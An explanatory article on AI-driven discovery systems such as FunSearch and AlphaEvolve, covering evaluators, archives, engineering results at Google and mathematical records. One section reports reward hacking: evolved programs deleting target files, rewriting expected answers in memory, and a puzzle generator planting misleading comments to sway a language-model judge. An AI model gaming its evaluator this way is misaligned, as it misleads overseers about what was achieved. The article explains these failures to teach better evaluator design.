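# Automated scientific discovery with AI: AlphaEvolve, AI-scientist pipelines and how they generate, test and build on candidate solutions

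## How a program can search for better programs

In automated scientific discovery, a computer system proposes answers to a research problem, tests them and improves on them, with little human help between attempts. Current systems use a large language model to propose the answers. This is a program, trained on vast amounts of text and code, that continues any text it is given (the prompt). Each proposed answer is called a candidate, and may be a computer program, a proof, a hypothesis or a research method.

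A discovery loop has three parts: a generator, an evaluator and inheritance. The generator proposes candidates and is either a language model or an agent. An agent is a language model that takes many steps with tools, such as running code, before it returns a result. The evaluator runs or checks each candidate and returns a score or a verdict. Inheritance is whatever passes from earlier candidates to later ones: code, notes, scores and sometimes a model's trained weights. Many loops keep an archive of earlier candidates and their scores, and start new attempts from it. Each candidate then has a lineage, the chain of parents that leads back to the starting program. An evolutionary search is a loop that keeps a population of candidates, varies the better ones and selects among the offspring.

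Without inheritance, the loop would ask the model the same question repeatedly and keep the best reply, so the thousandth attempt would start from the same place as the first. Language models often make plausible mistakes, and without an evaluator these would pass into the next prompt along with the good ideas.

### Packing four items

Suppose items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. Each bin can hold items with a total size of up to 10, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The items arrive with sizes 5, 4, 6 and 5, in that order.

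The starting program follows an old rule called first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with room. A language model receives this program and a request for a better one. It returns the same rule, except that the new version never leaves a gap of exactly 1.

| Item | First fit | First fit, but never leave a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1, now holding 5 | bin 1, now holding 5 |
| 4 | bin 1, now holding 9 | bin 2, now holding 4 |
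| 6 | bin 2, now holding 6 | bin 2, now holding 10 |
| 5 | bin 3, now holding 5 | bin 1, now holding 10 |
| Bins used | 3 | 2 |

The items add up to 20, so no rule could use fewer than two bins. The evaluator runs both programs, counts the bins and returns the count as a negative number, so that higher is better. The old rule scores −3 and the new one −2. Both programs go into the archive with their scores.

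The next prompt lists the two programs from lower to higher score, labelled version 0 and version 1. It ends with the first line of a version 2, and the model writes the rest. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes prompts of this form for FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Version 2 might avoid gaps of 2 as well, or it might crash. The system discards programs that crash and scores those that run, which can then become parents.

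### Why the search is for programs

A packing rule applies to any delivery. One could instead search directly for a packing, such as item one in bin 1 and item two in bin 2. That would be easy for these four items, but the resulting list would not help with the next delivery. When items arrive one by one, a rule is the only thing that can be prepared in advance.

Searching for programs also helps when the goal is a single fixed object. A program of only a few lines generates the largest object FunSearch produced, a collection of 237,984 vectors. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), who worked with FunSearch's successor AlphaEvolve, give the reasoning in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. Many of the objects mathematicians look for have regular structure, so a short program can describe them. Improving the object itself step by step tends to get stuck at messy, mediocre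 solutions. Short programs can probably produce few of those, so a search among programs avoids most of them. There may also be many programs that produce the best object, which gives the search more ways to reach it.

This approach assumes that good solutions have short descriptions. Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about algorithms that surprised them, that nobody on the team knew beforehand whether this would be true for their main problem. Calling a language model also takes far more computation than making a small random change to a list of numbers. Where scoring takes very little computation, a conventional search can try so many more candidates that Georgiev and colleagues found its advantage hard to overcome.

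### High scores for the wrong reasons

When a shorter delivery contains only a 5 and then a 4, first fit puts both items into one bin. The improved rule opens a second bin because the first would have had a gap of 1, but no later items arrive to make the extra bin worthwhile. The rule has overfitted, meaning that it suits the cases the evaluator used and does worse on others. The usual guard is a held-out test, whose data or score stay outside the loop until the search ends. Keeping the delivery 5, 4 aside and trying both rules on it at the end would have revealed the weakness.

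A worse failure follows if the evaluator only counts bins. A program that packs no items uses no bins, so it scores 0, which beats −2. It enters the archive as the best program so far, and its code goes into the next prompt. Scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem is called evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking. A held-out test that uses the same count won't catch it, because the program can leave the new items unpacked too. The evaluator has to check that every item is in a bin and that no bin is overfull. The bin-packing code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published with FunSearch checks that the packing is valid before it counts bins, and returns no score if the check fails.

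The flaw has a long history. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects earlier examples, including one similar to the skipped items. Researchers used GenProg, an evolutionary program-repair tool, on a faulty sorting program, and their test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Another experiment scored programs by how close their output came to a target stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all the other programs received perfect scores.

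In Dharna and colleagues, Novikov describes FunSearch programs that exploited their scoring by altering their own input data or returning complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. He suspects that searches over code are especially prone to this because a program can act on the system that runs it.

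### Four kinds of evaluator

An executable score, like the bin count, usually needs the fewest resources. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 150 evaluators at once on ordinary processors. The score also guides the search, because it separates a slightly better candidate from a slightly worse one long before either is good. It doesn't cover inputs that nobody ran or requirements that nobody wrote down. Some problems have no such gaps. Given a finite set of vectors, for example, a computer can test every combination, so the score is exactly the quantity that mathematicians care about. For other problems, the score only approximates the requirement. Georgiev and colleagues describe cases in which a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested a limited number of points, and the search exploited the gaps between them.

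A proof checker closes that gap, since a proof covers every case at once. Work in this field often uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a computer can verify. Its core, the kernel, checks each step in the same way whether a person or a program wrote the proof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which a model explores and Lean verifies what it finds. Software engineers also use Lean. According to the Lean website, Amazon's cloud division uses it to verify Cedar, the division's access-control language.

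Writing a proof out in full formal detail takes a lot of work. In 2025 Georgiev and colleagues obtained a complete Lean proof for one three-dimensional construction, with the help of another AI system, because the argument was elementary and Lean's library already contained the steps it needed. They checked the proofs for the four- and five-dimensional versions by hand. Lean's result is also only pass or fail, which gives a search little information about which failed attempts are closer to working. For that reason Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope.

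noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company's guide to one release of Lean-checked proofs, lists three problems a proof checker can miss: the proof may rest on added assumptions, a placeholder called "sorry" may stand in for part of it, or the formal statement may differ from the claim in the title. The last is the hardest to spot, and only a human reader can judge it. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced on a Lean forum a full formalization, free of "sorry", of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Within five minutes, a reader replied by quoting a line whose comment labelled the zeta function, the central object of that hypothesis, a stub, so the proof could be flawless without establishing anything about the real function.

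Many questions, such as whether a puzzle is interesting or a paper is sound, have no formula or formal statement. For these, developers often use a second language model as the judge, which adds one model call per candidate. The judge can miss what a careful reader would catch, and the text it is judging can sway it. Dharna and colleagues describe how this happened in ACES, a system that generated programming puzzles while a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The generator began to put comments at the top of simple, unrelated code, claiming that the code required advanced techniques. The labelling model repeated these claims, and the archive filled with puzzles that seemed varied. The developers responded by removing the comments before showing the code to the judge. Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a model give unsafe replies, found prompts that led the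 scoring model to mark safe replies as unsafe. These crowded the archive until the researchers replaced the score with side-by-side comparisons.

The last kind is a physical experiment. It doesn't rely on a simulation that might be wrong, but it uses up materials and time on real equipment, and its results include only what the instruments measure. In one story from Dharna and colleagues, researchers trained a neural network, with no language model involved, to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used magnetic coils intended for another purpose, in a way that put heavy strain on the machine, which the score didn't measure. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again, and the team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it.

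### From genetic programming to FunSearch

People were using genetic programming to evolve programs long before language models could write them. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) gives a simple example, in which the goal was a program that could sort a list of numbers. The algorithm started with random programs and scored each one by how far the numbers in its output were from their correct places in the sorted list. It bred two programs by cutting both at the same randomly chosen line and swapping the pieces. It repeated these steps until one of the programs could sort.

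Cutting and swapping code at random wastes many attempts, and a specialist has to design better operators for each new problem. FunSearch instead uses a language model to change the code. Because the model was trained on human code, its changes are far more likely to be sensible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published the work online in December 2023, in a *Nature* paper dated 18 January 2024.

FunSearch evolves one function inside a fixed program, or skeleton, that a person writes. For bin packing, the skeleton places the items, and the evolved function only rates how desirable each bin is. The archive is divided into separate populations called islands. To build a prompt, FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a top program of a surviving island,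 so that one unpromising approach cannot take over the search.

The method needs many attempts. The published results took around a million model samples, and one took about two million. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that repeating a two-million-sample experiment costs $800 to $1,400 and takes two days of computing. It also reports tests of the system's parts on one hard problem. The full system reached the best possible answer in two runs out of five. With inheritance switched off, so that every prompt showed only the starting program, no run did. Five runs are few, but the full system's average score was also better. When random, hand-designed mutations replaced the language model, the results fell well short even after 50 million programs.

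FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an *n*-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and the grid wraps around at the edges. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions the record was 496 points, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, though only four of its 140 runs reached that size.

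The second cap-set result concerns how fast the largest cap set grows as *n* increases. Its size is roughly a constant raised to the power *n*, and before FunSearch the best proven lower bound on that constant was 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. When they restricted the search to objects with that symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202, a larger gain than the first.

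Other constructions have since improved on FunSearch's lower bound. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proves that the constant exceeds 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on the previous one, but the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.7551. FunSearch's 512-point cap set was still the record for eight dimensions in November 2026, when *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) presented a record 1,104-point cap set in nine dimensions. The two outer layers of that larger set are copies of the 512-point set in different coordinates.

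The bin-packing results are more open to dispute. FunSearch started from best fit, the rule that puts each item into the fullest bin that can take it, and evolved rules that beat it on held-out deliveries. On one standard set of problems, the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins fell from 4.94% to 2.47%. On deliveries of 100,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (a bell-like curve), it fell from 3.79% to 0.03%. Like the one in the table above, several of the rules fill a bin if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave a gap large enough to be useful.

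They also share its weakness. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analysed a FunSearch rule for bins of 150 and items between 20 and 100, where no item can fill a gap smaller than 20. With fewer than 90 items, the rule does worse on average than best fit, for the same reason that the toy rule fails on 5, 4. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested three FunSearch rules and seven others on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall. The FunSearch rule for Weibull-distributed items came last on every collection by average excess bins, including one that also had Weibull-distributed items. FunSearch's held-out deliveries came from the same distributions as its training deliveries, so testing on them could not expose a rule that fails on other distributions.

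Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that these rules amount to a discovery. They found no earlier study of bin packing with these item sizes, so there was no established record to beat. The Weibull rule was so opaque that they had to work out its behaviour by experiment, and the threshold that governs it does not appear in its code. They then wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds that, after a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, slightly outperforms FunSearch's rule on the kind of problem it was made for. They concede that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them. Their criticism does not apply to the cap sets, because anyone can check the 512 points and new data cannot change the result.

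FunSearch has become cheap to run. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a pure mathematics study, the model calls for all the FunSearch experiments cost roughly $10, and using larger models did not visibly improve the results. The paper also reports that programs evolved on a fixed set of cases tend to generalize poorly to cases outside that set.

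## AlphaEvolve: how it works and what it improved at Google

AlphaEvolve can change whole files of code, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, rewrote one short function at a time. Google has used AlphaEvolve on its data centers, its chips and the software that trains its models. Google DeepMind introduced the system in May 2025 with a white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which describes its search loop in enough detail to follow a single candidate through it.

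### One iteration, step by step

The user starts with a program that already works, even if it works poorly. Special comments mark the beginning and end of each part that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The marked parts can be as simple as a one-line function that returns a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score, and can provide background material such as equations or research papers.

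Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to recognize images. The marked parts contain the network's design and training settings. One score is the share of images the network labels correctly, and another takes the network's confidence into account.

Each iteration begins with AlphaEvolve's archive, the program database, which supplies a parent program for the model to modify and some other programs as inspiration. In the illustration, the parent labels 86.2% of images correctly, compared with 79.6% for an older, simpler network.

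A component called the prompt sampler then writes a prompt containing both programs with their scores, rules for the format of the reply and a request for a new idea. Users can supply several wordings for parts of the prompt, and the sampler picks among them at random so that the prompts vary. A language model can also write extra instructions, which AlphaEvolve keeps in a separate database and evolves alongside the programs.

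Next, a Gemini model proposes a change. In the illustration, it describes a network with only three blocks of layers as too simple and replaces them with six. It also switches to a training algorithm that discourages large weights. The model writes its changes as diffs, each of which gives an exact passage from the parent program and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the diffs to produce the child program. The model therefore doesn't have to copy out hundreds of unchanged lines, although users can ask for a complete rewrite when the code is short.

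AlphaEvolve splits these calls between a cheaper model and a stronger one. In the 2025 experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, while Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. Georgiev and colleagues later found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but that runs with only the stronger model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed the two.

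The evaluator then runs the child program. Training a large network for every candidate would use most of the computing budget on bad ideas, so the user can arrange the tests in a cascade, from easy to hard. A small trial first catches programs that crash, and a candidate then reaches each later stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing for testing a single candidate if many machines share the work. A separate language model can also grade candidates on qualities such as simplicity.

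Finally, the child goes into the database, along with its scores and output, and can become a parent. Many iterations run at the same time, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others.

### MAP-Elites and islands

The AlphaEvolve database draws on two older methods, MAP-Elites and islands, to keep the search from narrowing to a single design. If the database always supplied the program with the highest score, the search would soon be making small changes to that one design. It might never develop a better design, because the first versions would score lower than the program it had already refined.

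Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of a search for fast robots. The user chooses a few features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The algorithm keeps the fastest robot it has found for each cell, including the cell for tall, heavy robots, even if all of those are slow.

The grid below does the same for packing rules like those in the previous section, with program length and running time as the features. Each cell shows the score of the best program found so far in that cell. A program's score is the negative of the number of bins it used on a large delivery.

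| | Under 1 ms | 1 to 10 ms | Over 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 lines | −212 | −209 | empty |
| 11 to 50 lines | −210 | −204 | −203 |
| Over 50 lines | empty | −207 | −201 |

Suppose the next candidate has 8 lines, takes 20 milliseconds and scores −211. Only one program in the grid scores lower, but the candidate's cell is empty, so the algorithm adds it. Another candidate has 30 lines, takes 5 milliseconds and scores −206. It scores higher than five of the eight programs now in the grid, but the program in its own cell scores −204, so the algorithm discards it. If it had scored −202, it would have replaced that program.

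In the basic version of MAP-Elites, each new parent comes from a randomly chosen cell, so the short, fast rule at −212 is as likely to be chosen as the best rule, at −201. Changing that rule may produce a program that belongs in a different cell and beats the one already there. Mouret and Clune suggest that this is why the method often finds a better overall solution than a search that pursues only the highest score, although they describe their experiments as preliminary.

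MAP-Elites protects differences only in the features that someone chose. Two packing rules of the same length and speed compete for one cell even if they rest on unrelated ideas, and one can eliminate the other by scoring slightly higher. Islands, the separate populations that FunSearch also used, let the two rules improve separately without competing. However, a good idea on one island doesn't help the others until a program moves across.

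The white paper covers the database in one paragraph and doesn't name any grid features. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. Scoring programs on several metrics also adds variety. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one metric. They suspect that programs that excel on different metrics tend to be built differently, so including several of them in a prompt leads the model to more varied proposals.

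### What changed since FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function | an entire file |
| Length of that code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluation of one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can take hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
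| Model samples | millions | thousands are enough |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | better results with the strongest models |
| Prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

Several of these changes depend on one another. Evaluations that take hours are practical only if the search needs only thousands of candidates, which requires a model whose proposals are usually worth testing. The table describes each system's typical behaviour, not results from running both on the same problem.

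The white paper also reports ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The main test was the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. One variant used only a small language model, another had no background material in its prompts, and a third could not evolve its own instructions. A fourth could change only the loss function, the formula that measures how far the evolving program is from a correct answer. The fifth could not build on earlier programs. On a second problem, about how many spheres can touch a central one, the researchers removed only the background material and the ability to build on earlier programs.

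The full system did better than every variant. The results are averages over three runs, and the paper shows them only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much each part matters. The variant without inheritance is also a weak baseline. Doing better than it shows that earlier candidates are useful, but a much simpler procedure than AlphaEvolve's might use them just as well. Other researchers have since tested this possibility.

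### Engineering results at Google and PacBio

Google has published two main batches of engineering results. The first came with the white paper and an announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The second came in a post marking the system's first anniversary, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Target | Result | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | the rule then in use | in production, measured after rollout |
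| Matrix kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster, cutting training time by 1% | a rule designed by experts | in production |
| FlashAttention kernel | up to 32.5% faster | code already optimized by a compiler | measured on one GPU configuration, no deployment reported |
| DeepConsensus, for DNA sequencing | 30% fewer variant-detection errors | the earlier version | on sale in PacBio's instruments |
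| Power-flow model | feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | the model before the changes | model output, no use on a grid reported |
| Spanner database | write amplification down 20% | the earlier rules | no deployment or measurement details given |

All the figures in the table are Google's own. Only the DeepConsensus work has a published account from another organization, PacBio, which sells the improved product.

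The scheduling result has the clearest chain of evidence. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers, faces a packing problem in which every item has two sizes, because a job needs both processing power (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining processors can't take another job. The evolved rule gives each suitable machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

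where *c* is the fraction of the machine's free CPU that the job would use and *m* is the same fraction for memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5, so the score is −3. On a machine with 20 CPUs and 10 GB free, *c* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.8, so the score is about −9. Placing the job there would leave 18 CPUs but only 2 GB of memory free. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when the two fractions are equal, so the rule favors machines whose free resources match the proportions of the job.

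An early version of AlphaEvolve developed this rule from the one in production. The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that replayed past workloads. The new rule beat the old one on recent workloads held out for testing, and the team deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and by May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine that can't handle it. Novikov and colleagues chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

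The Gemini result concerns a kernel, a small program for one operation on a specialized chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices on Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), by cutting the matrices into smaller tiles. AlphaEvolve evolved only the rule that chooses the tile sizes, so no candidate could change the result of the multiplication. The team collected matrix sizes from real users of the kernel, used half of them in the search and held out the other half for testing. Google's white paper and announcement both say that the search took days, but the white paper says the earlier effort took several months of engineering, while the announcement says weeks. The white paper describes the benefit to Gemini's own development as moderate so far, with months between rounds of improvement.

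FlashAttention is a fast method for computing attention, the central calculation in most language models. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention that engineers do not normally touch. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper also reports a 15% speedup in the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs.

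In a fourth result from 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and chip designers validated the change and included it in an upcoming chip. The result is less impressive given that, according to the white paper, Google's other design tools independently found the same inefficiency at a later stage. The 2026 post describes a counterintuitive circuit design in the next generation of TPUs, but gives no figures for power, area or speed.

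DeepConsensus is a neural network that corrects errors in DNA sequences by combining repeated readings of the same molecule. Google developed it with PacBio, a maker of sequencing machines. PacBio's *Improving HiFi sequencing accuracy with Google DeepConsensus and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus using an abandoned idea. Google's team had tried comparing predicted and true sequences only within a narrow band, so that distant parts of the sequence would not add noise during training. Early experiments showed no measurable gain, but some of the code stayed in the project. AlphaEvolve tuned this code until it improved accuracy, and the team then extended the method with AlphaEvolve and Gemini.

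Unlike Google, PacBio measures the gain by the share of reads that reach 99.9% accuracy, which rose from 47.9% to 53.2%. Technology Networks, a science news site, reports that the product release with these updates is shipping worldwide.

Power flow is the problem of deciding how much each generator on an electricity grid should produce to meet demand at low cost. A solution must also stay within physical limits, such as the capacity of the lines. Google had trained a neural network to propose solutions quickly, but 86% of them broke at least one limit and needed extensive repair. After AlphaEvolve's changes, fewer than 12% did. The post doesn't identify the grids or test cases.

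Spanner, Google's large distributed database, first writes new data to storage in small batches and later merges them into larger files, so it writes the same data several times. Write amplification is the amount the system writes divided by the amount the user asked it to write. If storing 1 GB required 10 GB of writing, a 20% reduction would lower that to 8 GB. AlphaEvolve changed the rules that govern the merging. The same post reports that AlphaEvolve took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to drop from a cache. It also reports that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage.

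### Faster computing on encrypted data

Most of these accounts leave out how much work went into preparing the search, but Gorantala and colleagues, a team from Google and Georgia Tech, describe their preparation in detail. They used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to a cloud provider and receive an encrypted result that only the hospital can read. These calculations take 100 to 100,000 times as much computing and memory as ordinary ones. TPUs could help, but their speed depends heavily on how a program arranges its data, and the compiler hides most of those details from programmers.

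The engineers supplied prompts that told the model to act as an expert in TPU programming and listed the chip's speeds and memory sizes. Each request also included one of four suggestions, chosen at random, such as finding a new way to hide memory delays behind computation. The prompts steered the search toward implementing known algorithms better rather than inventing new ones, whose security would be harder to judge.

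The engineers used well-optimized code from two existing libraries as starting programs and chose which functions AlphaEvolve could change. At first they let it change only the multiplication of polynomials, but faster multiplication did not make the whole operation faster. They then let it change more of the code and scored each candidate on the time for the complete operation, which fell from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds.

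Designing the evaluator took the most care. Each candidate had to compile and give correct results on random inputs, both part by part and as a whole. The full test encrypted some data, ran the calculation, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer. If a candidate changed the encryption settings, the evaluator checked that they still met a standard level of security. It also ran long calculations to check that the result could still be decrypted. Only candidates that passed were scored, based on their running time on a real TPU. Later prompts included a record of where that time was spent.

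Even so, in early attempts to evolve a logic gate, the tests did not cover every value of a lookup table with three inputs, so candidate solutions could exploit the evaluator. The engineers changed the evaluator to check all the values.

The search ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPU chips. For one encryption scheme, it made a central operation 2.5 times as fast, cutting the time from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The largest single improvement came from removing a conversion of numbers to an 8-bit format, which was unnecessary because the values already fitted the format they were in. Removing it nearly halved the remaining running time. For a second scheme, which handles lists of decimal numbers, the search made two operations 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

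An engineer reviews the best program before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to automate this review by checking that the new code behaves exactly like the old, but they call that an unsolved research problem. Outsiders can inspect the changes for the first scheme in Google's open-source Jaxite library, but they can't inspect the data-center results.

Preparation on this scale is not unusual. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions.

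### AlphaEvolve as a commercial product

In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for businesses. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

Google runs the language models and the program database, and the customer runs the evaluator. The customer's computer fetches a candidate, tests it and sends back the scores and short notes about what went wrong, so customers execute code that no person has read. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* tells them to stop any candidate after 30 minutes at most and give it a very low score. It also advises rejecting candidates that contain certain commands, including those that run code hidden in text. A run can cover up to 100,000 candidates and last up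 to seven days. Customers can combine two models and set the share of calls that each receives. Since October 26, 2026, the default has been a single model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends established methods over AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where they find exact solutions and will probably do better. The API reference also warns against starting from a program that is already close to optimal. But Gorantala and colleagues started from well-optimized code and more than doubled its speed, so engineers may not know how close to optimal their code is until they try AlphaEvolve on it.

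In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) collect reports from early customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, which saves its staff over 15,000 kilometers of travel. The retailer Coolblue cut its demand forecast error by more than 5% in about 200 iterations. Its score included an extra penalty for predicting too little demand, since that would leave it short of stock. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, says that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

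The seller selected these success stories and included no customers for whom the search found nothing. Some of the stories also contain claims that go beyond the evidence. A group at Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s mortality formula with no prior knowledge of the literature, but the text used to train its Gemini models may well include that formula. Google DeepMind reported a 10% gain for the advertising company WPP in its 2026 post, while WPP's own statement two months later put the gain between 5% and 10%, depending on the use.

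## AlphaEvolve on open problems in mathematics

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the standard method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody improved on that for matrices of complex numbers until 2025, when AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Like most of AlphaEvolve's results in mathematics, the method is a construction, an explicit object that a computer can check and score.

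### From 49 multiplications to 48

Multiplying two complex numbers is a simple example of how to save a multiplication. The product of *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di* is (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*, which takes four multiplications to compute directly. But *ad* + *bc* equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, so three multiplications are enough, with some extra additions.

Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His formulas still work when the entries are matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven number multiplications, for a total of 49.

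With the same nesting, removing one multiplication makes a larger difference as the matrices grow. Applied to blocks, a 48-multiplication method handles 16×16 matrices with 48², or 2,304, multiplications, where Strassen's needs 2,401. For *n*×*n* matrices, with *n* a power of 4, the count is *n* raised to the power log₄ 48, about 2.792, compared with log₄ 49, about 2.807, for Strassen's method. At *n* = 1,024, that is 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or about 10% fewer. Additions don't affect the exponent, because adding two large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them, but they do affect the running time of a real program.

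According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by evolving optimization programs that searched numerically for ways to multiply matrices. The score favored programs that found good methods reliably. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, the evolved programs matched the best known number of products in 38, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two.

The 48-multiplication method has complex coefficients, so it requires complex arithmetic even when both matrices are real. A month after the white paper, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed that requirement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a symmetry (a transformation that turns one valid method into another) that made every coefficient rational. Their version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0, such as arithmetic on single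 bits, for which a 47-multiplication method already existed. The same technique gave a rational version of another AlphaEvolve result, which had reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has since presented a rational 48-multiplication method with better numerical accuracy.

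### The exponent is exactly 9/4

The exponent 2.792 was never near the record. Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the lowest exponent that any method can approach, and by 2025 they had proved that ω is below 2.371339. They used the laser method, an indirect technique that produces algorithms far too slow at any practical size. Its last step is a large numerical optimization problem, and any solution that satisfies the constraints proves an upper bound on ω.

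In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reformulated the problem so that they could solve a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000 in earlier work. Their own optimizer lowered the upper bound on the exponent by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimizer, which brought the bound down to 2.371177. About 40% of the total gain of 0.000162 came from AlphaEvolve.

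The record, published in August 2026, lasted until October 6, when OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof begins with polynomials and doesn't use the laser method. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) rebuilds it as an explicit algorithm that shows where the saving arises.

To multiply a polynomial *A* by *c* + 1 others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, using only *c* multiplications, one first forms the differences *P*₁ − *zP*₂, *P*₂ − *zP*₃ and so on, where *z* is the variable, and multiplies each by *A*. One then multiplies the results by 1, *z*, *z*² and so on, which only shifts their coefficients, and adds them up. The middle terms cancel, leaving *AP*₁ minus *z*ᶜ times the product of *A* and the last polynomial. If *c* is large enough, these two terms have no powers of *z* in common, so one can read off *AP*₁ and then recover the other products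 one by one from the multiplied differences.

This alone gains nothing, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from. But a stretch of zeros lies between the two surviving products, and part of one more product fits there without making the inputs any longer. The result is *c* + 2 outputs from *c* multiplications. Repeating the construction in many variables compounds the gain, and Pass converts it into matrix multiplication with any exponent above

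(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

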